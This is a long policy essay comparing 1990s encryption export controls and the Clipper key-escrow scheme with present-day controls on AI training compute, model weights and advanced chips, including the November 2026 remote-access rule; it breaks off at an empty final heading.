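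Even a machine a million times faster than EFF's would need more than 8,000 times the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years) to search every 128-bit key. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a DES key, and a millionfold speedup makes up for only about 20 of them, because a million is roughly 2<sup>20</sup>. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, a millionfold gain would take about 40 years, and it would take 144 years before a machine as cheap as EFF's could search every 128-bit key in nine days.

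This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has no shortcut, such as a flaw in the cipher or a stolen key. A longer key protects only new messages, so someone who had recorded DES traffic in 1990 could have read it with EFF's machine in 1998.

The export rules of the 1990s, which at different times limited keys to 40 and 56 bits, prevented foreign customers of American companies from simply lengthening their keys to keep up with faster computers. Every improvement in computers therefore weakened the products they had. Cryptographers had expected this. Dr. Dobb's Journal noted that forecasts since the late 1970s of the falling cost of a DES-breaking machine had proved accurate.

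### Two effects of cheaper training

AI has no equivalent of adding one bit to an encryption key to offset a doubling of an attacker's computing power. More computing usually produces a more capable model for whoever has it, and a rival needs more computing or better methods to offset that gain.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces the falling cost of training AI models to two trends. First, hardware has improved: the number of operations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Second, better training methods need fewer operations to reach a given performance. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

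Cheaper computing has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so those with the most money can reach higher levels than before. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual whose budgets stay the same while efficiency improves. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large investor has reached capabilities the others cannot yet afford.

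Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cost after three years is $100 million divided by 3<sup>3</sup>, or about $3.7 million. If they become six times as efficient each year, it is about $460,000. If hardware price performance also doubles every two years, these costs fall further, to about $1.3 million and $160,000. But a developer that still spends $100 million gains by the same factor. At the threefold rate, and leaving hardware aside, it could train a model that would cost $2.7 billion with today's methods.

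By the same arithmetic, if one developer has *B* times as much money as another and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the poorer one needs log *B* / log *r* years to match what the richer one can do today. A group with $1 million would wait about 4.2 years for the $100 million capability at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of *B*, having a hundred times as much money gives only twice the lead of having ten times as much.

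The leading developers have increased their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, compute grows 125-fold in three years, on top of any gain from better methods. A follower with a fixed budget can therefore keep matching older frontier models while falling further behind the newest.

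### How fast training costs fall

The report on AI safety cites a 2024 study that found efficiency growing two to six times a year. Other estimates have clustered in the middle of that range. A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three, including one that the required compute halves every eight months (2.8 times a year) and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But recent work has widened the range.

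Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They combined scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they needed to know how much capability extra computing adds when the methods stay the same. They inferred this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained in the same way. Two generations gave estimates of fourfold and fivefold a year, but the third gave twentyfold, so the overall estimate depends heavily on a dozen models.

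The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, published a much higher estimate the same month. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

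Two newer estimates have not settled the matter. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviews published figures from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives a best guess of 10 (80 percent interval 2 to 50). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four earlier estimates and gets about 2.5 times a year (range roughly 1.5 to 7.5). This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because half its weight comes from the cost of running models.

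| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range | Cost after three years of a $100 million capability, at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | About $6 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | About $460,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | $100,000 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | $12,500 |

The lowest cost in the table is hard to believe because it extends MIRI's one-year forecast to three years. A rate that followers achieve while catching up quickly may not last that long.

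Poor data explain much of the disagreement. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, models soon score so well on each test that it no longer distinguishes between them, and some developers train models specifically for the tests. The estimates also count different things. Epoch AI's essay argues that better training data, including text generated by other models, may account for most of the gains researchers had credited to better algorithms. It cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that retained 97 percent of the original's capabilities for about 3 percent of the training compute.

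A follower can save money by distillation only after someone else has built the model to copy, so catching up may be much cheaper than the frontier estimates imply. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, which may be one reason their rate is lower than MIRI's.

### What it takes to run a model

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is a MIRI paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI. It estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

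The main requirement is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 1.02 trillion parameters stored at about one byte each, so it takes up about a terabyte. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, specifies eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server and have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which reduces the arithmetic.

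The largest open-weight models need somewhat more memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, according to the description published with it, also titled *Kimi K3*. Even at four bits each, the weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for eight H200s but fits on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

People who do not want their own server can pay for what they use. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, output as long as a 100,000-word book costs about $2.

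The cost of running models is falling too. Tadepalli cites a study of open-weight models which found that the cost of reaching a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, not counting cheaper hardware. Developers can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold. If the developer then publishes the weights, everyone who runs the model benefits from the extra training.

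A large company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which the owner of a single server cannot do. The same model can also give better answers when it has more computing time for each one. Large stocks of chips therefore remain valuable after a model is published.

### How long a large budget remains an advantage

The performance effect and growing budgets are two reasons to think the advantage will last. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers can hire the best researchers, keep their methods secret and design their own chips, all of which prevent followers from sharing fully in the efficiency gains.

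Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extended to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the trend gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Someone limited to 10<sup>16</sup> operations might have gained only about 20 times from a decade of better methods, less than the 32 times expected from better hardware. The evidence for the gain at 10<sup>23</sup> operations is weak because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup>.

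AI systems that do research could widen the gap further. In Tadepalli's model, computing power and efficiency together determine how much research these systems can do, so a developer with more chips effectively has more researchers. In 49 percent of his simulation runs, better software produced faster and faster progress without more chips or people, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability because the data are too poor.

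Barnett argues that the cost of computing will become less of a barrier. If efficiency keeps improving, he writes, controlling AI by limiting access to computing will probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. These controls could fail sooner if developers learn to split a large training run among many small sites that inspectors don't monitor.

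Budgets cannot keep growing at their present rate either. If training compute grows fivefold a year while hardware price performance doubles every two years, spending has to grow about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $44 billion in three years. Pilz and colleagues also expect followers to catch up wherever extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little value.

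Both arguments can be right, because a rich developer may stay ahead without keeping any particular capability to itself. A government that fears being overtaken by a rival state cares most about that lead. If it fears widespread access to a dangerous capability instead, it cares about when many people will be able to afford that capability, which a newer frontier model does not change.

The open-weight lag of four to seven months suggests that large budgets currently give only a short lead. A follower with a fifth of the leader's training compute would need about 18 months to catch up at a threefold annual rate, 11 at a sixfold rate and 6 at a twentyfold rate. The measured lag fits the faster rates better, as expected if distillation helps followers, but this is only a rough check.

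Cheaper computing also makes fixed numerical limits obsolete. A limit on key length left lawful products too weak to protect their users, whereas a limit on training compute lets increasingly capable models fall below it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years. To keep covering that capability, a government would have to lower its threshold about 200-fold, which would also cover many more developers.

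The comparison holds best for published weights, which people can run with far less hardware than it took to train them. It holds partly for research knowledge, which more people can use as training gets cheaper. It fails for hosted models and chips, because more computing keeps adding capability in AI, whereas a user of encryption needs only an ordinary computer.

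## Where can a licensing rule take hold?

A licensing rule requires sellers to get the government's permission before they export, so how much it affects foreign buyers depends on whether they can get an equivalent product elsewhere. By the late 1990s, foreign buyers could get encryption products from suppliers in dozens of countries. Far fewer companies make AI chips, although Chinese companies have found ways to use the best chips without importing them.

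### How encryption licensing worked

Until the end of 1996, most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of military goods, along with tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell a listed encryption product abroad went through three steps.

1. It asked the State Department which agency's rules applied. The department passed some products, such as those that only verified identities or protected bank machines, to the Commerce Department, which had looser rules.
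2. If the product stayed on the list, the company applied for a license, naming the buyer and the intended use.
3. The NSA examined the product and advised on the application. It published no full standard for what it would approve, and the law barred courts from reviewing the decision to list a product as a munition.

Exporting without a license could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

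A company selling boxed software through thousands of shops could not name its buyers in advance. In 1992, the software industry and the government agreed on a shortcut. If a mass-market program used the ciphers RC2 or RC4 with keys of at most 40 bits, the State Department would transfer it to the Commerce Department after a review of about a week, and the company could then sell it almost anywhere.

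Companies responded by making weaker versions for foreigners. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The version the government let Netscape export could no longer protect a customer from anyone with access to a laboratory's idle machines.

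When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996, the new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a plan to build key recovery, a form of key escrow, into later products. Companies had to renew the permission every six months and show progress on the plan. The government had no power to require key recovery in products sold at home, so it used the export license as leverage over their design.

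The table shows how far the government relaxed the limits in eight years.

| Rules from | What companies could export without a license for each buyer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One review of the product |
| January 1997 | Products with 56-bit keys | A key-recovery plan, with renewal every six months |
| December 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, and longer keys for banks, insurers and certain other buyers | One review of the product |
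| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | One review, some sales reports, and no sales to seven embargoed countries |

In January 2000, the Commerce Department gave published source code the easiest treatment. A programmer could post it publicly without any review after sending the department a copy or the web address. The department did not count posting code on an open website as knowingly exporting it to embargoed countries, even though people there could read it. It later extended this treatment to free programs compiled from such code. Since 2021 it has asked for notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The government thus largely stopped trying to control code that anyone could download, while keeping some oversight of companies with products and customers.

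### Foreign suppliers and other governments

Under ordinary export law, a company can argue that a control is pointless because foreign companies already sell the same thing. Clinton ruled out that argument for encryption in a 1996 order. He declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not examine foreign availability without exposing secrets.

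Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany.

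Neither survey measured how many people used the products, and a long list of products doesn't help people much if they use whatever comes with their computer. Only about a fifth of the products on the 1999 list were definitely strong, but a determined buyer needed just one and could choose among suppliers in many countries.

A similar list of leading AI models would be mostly American and Chinese. That may still be enough foreign supply where weights are published, because one company can supply the world with a single upload. But having so few sources also makes the foreign supply easier to cut off. The Chinese government could stop most of the strongest open-weight releases with one rule, whereas no government in 1999 could have shut down the encryption industries of 35 countries.

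Some governments went further than Washington and required licenses to use encryption domestically. France had long treated it as military equipment, and a 1990 law still required prior authorization to use it for secrecy. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption freely if an approved third party held their keys. In January 1999, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would drop this approach, saying it restricted lawful use without helping the authorities much against criminals. Two months later the government lifted restrictions on using keys of up to 128 bits, and a 2004 law removed the remaining limits on use.

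China moved toward stricter rules in the same year. Regulations issued in October 1999 treated the technology in commercial encryption products as a state secret, required approval to make or sell them, and required people to use only approved products. After foreign companies objected, officials explained in 2000 that the rules covered only products whose core function was encryption, which left out ordinary phones and browsers. A law in force since January 2020 is more permissive, but it keeps import licenses and export controls for encryption that affects national security. A state willing to regulate its citizens' use of encryption can therefore keep a licensing system for decades, provided it exempts the products everyone needs.

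### A second attempt to license software

Governments tried to license another kind of software in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its list. Its members wanted to restrain companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, whose hacking tools some governments had used against dissidents.

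The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Anyone crossing a border with an infected phone would be carrying such software, so the members controlled the tools for creating, delivering and commanding it, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

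The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft American version in May 2015. It would have required a license for every destination except Canada. Officials would generally have refused licenses for tools that included rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine) or exploits for unknown flaws.

Security researchers objected that the draft would hamper defense. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and explains the method to the software's maker. Under the draft, explaining it to a maker abroad could have counted as an export of controlled technology. A company with engineers from several countries might have needed licenses for a discussion in one office. Google said it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. After receiving more than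 260 comments, BIS abandoned the draft.

American negotiators then reopened negotiations on the international text. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The United States adopted the narrower controls in October 2021, with an exception that allows most sales to most countries but excludes many government buyers. The rules took effect in March 2022.

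This version is more workable because spyware companies have contracts and identifiable customers. Licensing still restricts sales only if the government is willing to refuse licenses. Italy had allowed Hacking Team to export to many countries and withdrew that permission only in 2016, the year after leaked company emails exposed its customers. Israel, which is outside the arrangement but follows its lists, licensed the NSO Group's sales of Pegasus spyware.

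AI models that find software flaws raise the same problem of definition. One customer can use such a model to repair a program and another can use it to break in, so a rule that defines the model by what it can do will cover both uses.

### Model weights on the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule, under which BIS first controlled closed model weights in January 2025, avoided that problem by setting a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and required a license to export the weights, classified as 4E091, to any country. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total.

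The rule exempted published weights, which export law generally does not cover, and closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold for closed models would therefore have risen with the best open release. According to National Law Review, a model built on published weights was controlled only if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the operations used for the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could have added up to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> without needing a license.

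So a company could have needed a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them for everyone. The encryption rules of 2000 had the same oddity. Companies that keep their weights closed have commercial reasons to do so, which makes the oddity matter less for AI than it might seem.

An official could read the key length in an encryption product's specification and test it, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training compute by inspecting the weights file. BIS would therefore have had to rely on the developer's records to enforce its rule.

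The control was never tested in practice. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested. An interim final rule effective 19 November 2026 formally removed 4E091. The Commerce Department can still require a license by writing to a particular company, as it did in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but it no longer has a standing control on model weights as such.

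### How the chip rules set their limits

American controls on advanced AI chips began on 7 October 2022. Like the old key-length limits, they depended on technical thresholds, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made products that fell just below them. The 2022 rule combined a limit on processing speed with one on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China with most of the H100's processing power but slower connections.

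The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which introduced total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. If a chip can process numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840.

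Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but had fast memory, so it was suited to running models. BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, but its newer B200 exceeds them.

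### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as controls on China tightened. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention Chinese companies that rented chips without taking possession of them.

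The November 2026 rule addresses such rentals. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The embargoed group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

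The table converts the threshold into chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–220 |

This is very little computing power for training a leading model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about ten and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and about two years to match the largest known Chinese training runs. It is more useful for running models, since 200 B300s would fill 25 servers, each able to hold a copy of Kimi K3.

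An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among data centers, because data centers that pool their computing over a network count as one. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, as well as chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit (National Law Review, 2026). Chip suppliers must keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties file a report.

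The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The American government requires these licenses because it thinks chips may be diverted from these countries. The old munitions rules similarly required exporters to account for where an encryption product would end up.

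BIS says the "for an entity" wording has covered some rentals since 2023, including those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Members of Congress had understood the law differently. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler had told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and that the House had passed his bill to extend the controls to cover it.

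The rule can also affect hosted models. Holland & Knight points to a passage in the rule's preamble about data centers that serve a customer from a country outside the embargoed group, when that customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A foreign AI service could therefore count toward the limit even if its Chinese customers never rented a chip. The hardware license would then partly govern how people use the chips.

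### Are chips the chokepoint that encryption lacked?

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Governments that cooperate can regulate all of these companies, whereas no stage of producing encryption software depended on so few suppliers.

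Smuggling weakens the control, but chips remain easier to control than software. A 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In November 2026, American authorities were examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

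Anyone with one smuggled copy of PGP could make a million more, but a buyer of smuggled chips has to pay for each one. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. The price had surged, which suggests that smuggling had not met Chinese demand.

Rented computing has probably been a larger gap than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 it made up about a fifth of China's AI computing and about a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The article also cites an analysis suggesting that six leading Chinese models show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips,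 which Chinese developers could get only by renting or smuggling.

According to the article, the rule will give the United States about six more months of lead. That figure depends on an uncertain model of Chinese computing. In April 2026, the same authors estimated the rented share at more than a third, but they lowered the estimate after rebuilding the model. They also doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully. The rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals on its own. According to Downing, it required partners abroad to reserve at least 51 percent of their capacity for customers from outside China.

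If rentals supply a fifth of Chinese computing, the rest comes from other sources, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and have had trouble obtaining enough high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025, Chris McGuire forecast that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Forecasts like this could prove too low, since the controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. But chip factories take years to build and improve, a delay that the foreign encryption companies Hoffman counted did not face.

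Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this whole approach is outdated because smuggling has undermined enforcement and the technology has outgrown a policy centered on hardware. The capability of recent Chinese models partly supports the second point. Better methods, distillation and open weights let a developer do more with the chips it has. But the demand for rented and smuggled chips shows that Chinese companies still consider more hardware worth paying for.

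Controls can therefore restrict the supply of chips, though some chips still get through. They can limit how much computing power a Chinese company has and make it more expensive. They are much less able to keep a particular capability out of reach, because a few smuggled servers can run a published model.

### What licensing can do after publication

Licensing can still work at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues, but a weights file is no longer one of them once it is published. Licensing could still apply to the chips a user may need to run many copies or train the model further, and to the company a user may depend on to host it. It can also apply to a developer's next model while the weights are still private.

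Cloud companies are one possible target, because many customers would rather pay someone else to run an open-weight model than buy servers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give their weights away to sell the products and services around them. A government could restrict those sales, or bar companies under its authority from hosting a particular model. Either measure would inconvenience ordinary customers much more than a capable group that had downloaded the weights and owned a server.

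Some writers want governments to act before a model is published. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them, including open-weight ones. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng making the familiar objection that an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Just Security also expects export controls on open models to be porous, and prefers matching the form of release to each model's risks.

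Peng's objection is strong if the developer is foreign or the weights are already public. It is weaker for an unpublished American model that is well ahead of its foreign rivals, because refusing a license would delay access until someone else caught up. The lag is a few months, so the delay would be short. A government would have to judge whether defenders could use that time, for example to repair software flaws that the model had found.

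AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's October 2026 draft, which leaves hosted access alone, also covers deploying restricted models on servers abroad. According to The Straits Times, a Chinese company could get an automatic license for this if it owned the infrastructure. Beijing would thus let foreigners use the model while keeping the file under Chinese control. The American order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of models as well.

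The encryption comparison holds for published model weights, because a government cannot recall them by requiring a license. It also largely holds for research knowledge, which export rules exempt once it is public. The comparison fails for hosted models, because a government can enforce a rule against their owners, and for chips, because smugglers cannot copy them and few companies can make them.

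## Can government access be built into the product?

In 1993, the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption that investigators could unlock, but it dropped the idea within about five years. Some American lawmakers now want a way to check where exported AI chips are, and Nvidia has cited the earlier failure to argue against controls built into its products. The comparison holds well for a switch that could turn chips off remotely, but much less well for a check on their location.

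### How the Clipper chip worked

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The microchip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack had 80-bit keys, 24 bits longer than those of DES. A panel of outside experts examined the cipher for the government and concluded that it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did then. They assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, with each halving offsetting one of the 24 extra bits.

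Every chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts, each as long as the key. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep one part and the Treasury Department the other. Each bit of the key was 1 where the two parts differed and 0 where they matched. If the parts began 1011 and 0110, for example, the key began 1101. Someone with only one part could learn nothing about the key from it, because the missing part could combine with it to make any key.

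For each call, the two phones agreed on a new key. The chip encrypted that key with its own permanent key and sent the result, along with its serial number, in a data field with the call. Investigators with legal authorization could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's permanent key, combine them and decrypt the key to the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless this field was valid.

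The design depended on secrecy and hardware. If the NSA had published Skipjack, any company could have sold the cipher without the access field. But the secrecy also put off the cryptographers whose approval the government wanted.

### Why key escrow failed

Clipper was voluntary, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying large numbers of devices itself, and in February 1994 it adopted the technology as a federal standard. AT&T agreed to put the chip in a telephone, but few customers outside the government wanted one. The chips were expensive and came from a single supplier, and buyers had alternatives. In June 1993, an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one cipher whose keys the government held.

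The public disliked the plan too. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 comments NIST received were favorable, and that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll. Later that spring, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the chip's check on the access field was unreliable, so a user could use the encryption while denying investigators the key.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the "final death blow" to the chip. But the administration kept promoting key escrow for three more years, in versions where approved companies would hold the keys, and used export licenses to press manufacturers into adopting it. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, including former officials, company executives and privacy campaigners, to find out why the administration eventually stopped. They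 conclude that the main cause was industry's argument that foreigners would refuse to buy products to which Washington held the keys. No interviewee called Blaze's work decisive. The co-chair of the White House's encryption committee said its policy papers never treated the court cases as important, and he described PGP as background noise.

Other governments strengthened the industry's argument. The American plan needed partners abroad so that products with escrowed keys could be sold and used across borders. But in May 1997, a policy paper from the OECD, a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, did not endorse key escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected it.

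The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that some participants had reputations to protect. One of them, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the rest and credited the court rulings and public anger. Still, the officials closest to the policy mostly pointed to industry. The companies won the argument about foreign buyers without having to prove their claim. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the plan began, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought that escrow might have been acceptable abroad if each country had held the keys to products sold there.

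### A way in for others

Clipper's critics also objected more generally that any route for the authorities is a target for criminals and foreign spies. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen computer security specialists including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, explains this objection. Many modern messaging programs delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep the keys or another way of recovering the messages. It would also make systems more complicated, which creates flaws that designers fail to notice. Whoever held the keys would become an attractive target, since a single theft could expose millions of people. And if one government obtained access, others would demand it too.

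In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's telephone network in Greece and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Law-enforcement officials reply that denying them access also has victims. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that default encryption on phones would let people "place themselves beyond the law". Baker argues that criminals and terrorists now use unbreakable encryption, as the NSA had predicted. The British government compares encrypted accounts to physical property. A government spokesperson quoted in Alexander Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) said that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcels or car and that "the online world is no different". The specialists' objection is that built-in access would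 weaken security for every user, whereas a search warrant for one house does not weaken the locks on other houses.

The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept. Apple holds the keys to most customers' iCloud data by default and can answer lawful requests, so access by a provider is workable and not unusual. In 1994, Congress required American phone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. They had to decrypt a customer's calls only if they had supplied the encryption and could undo it. The hard cases are products whose makers have deliberately kept no key.

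Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection is one of these, because it leaves the keys to most iCloud data only on the customer's devices. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering it to new British users after a secret order, called a technical capability notice, required the company to retain the ability to read iCloud accounts. The government refused to admit that the order existed until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed it. The tribunal has not decided whether the order is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the government reportedly withdrew an earlier notice, and the later one is believed to cover only Britain. Users elsewhere can still turn the feature on, and iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted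 in Britain too, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. The government has therefore limited what Apple offers in one country, but Apple says it has never built a back door into any product.

Hosted AI models resemble ordinary iCloud storage more than Advanced Data Protection. The provider normally has to process each request in readable form, so it needs no special route for the authorities. Published weights are the opposite case, because users can remove the developer's safety controls and no receiving chip requires a valid access field.

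### Location checks and usage limits

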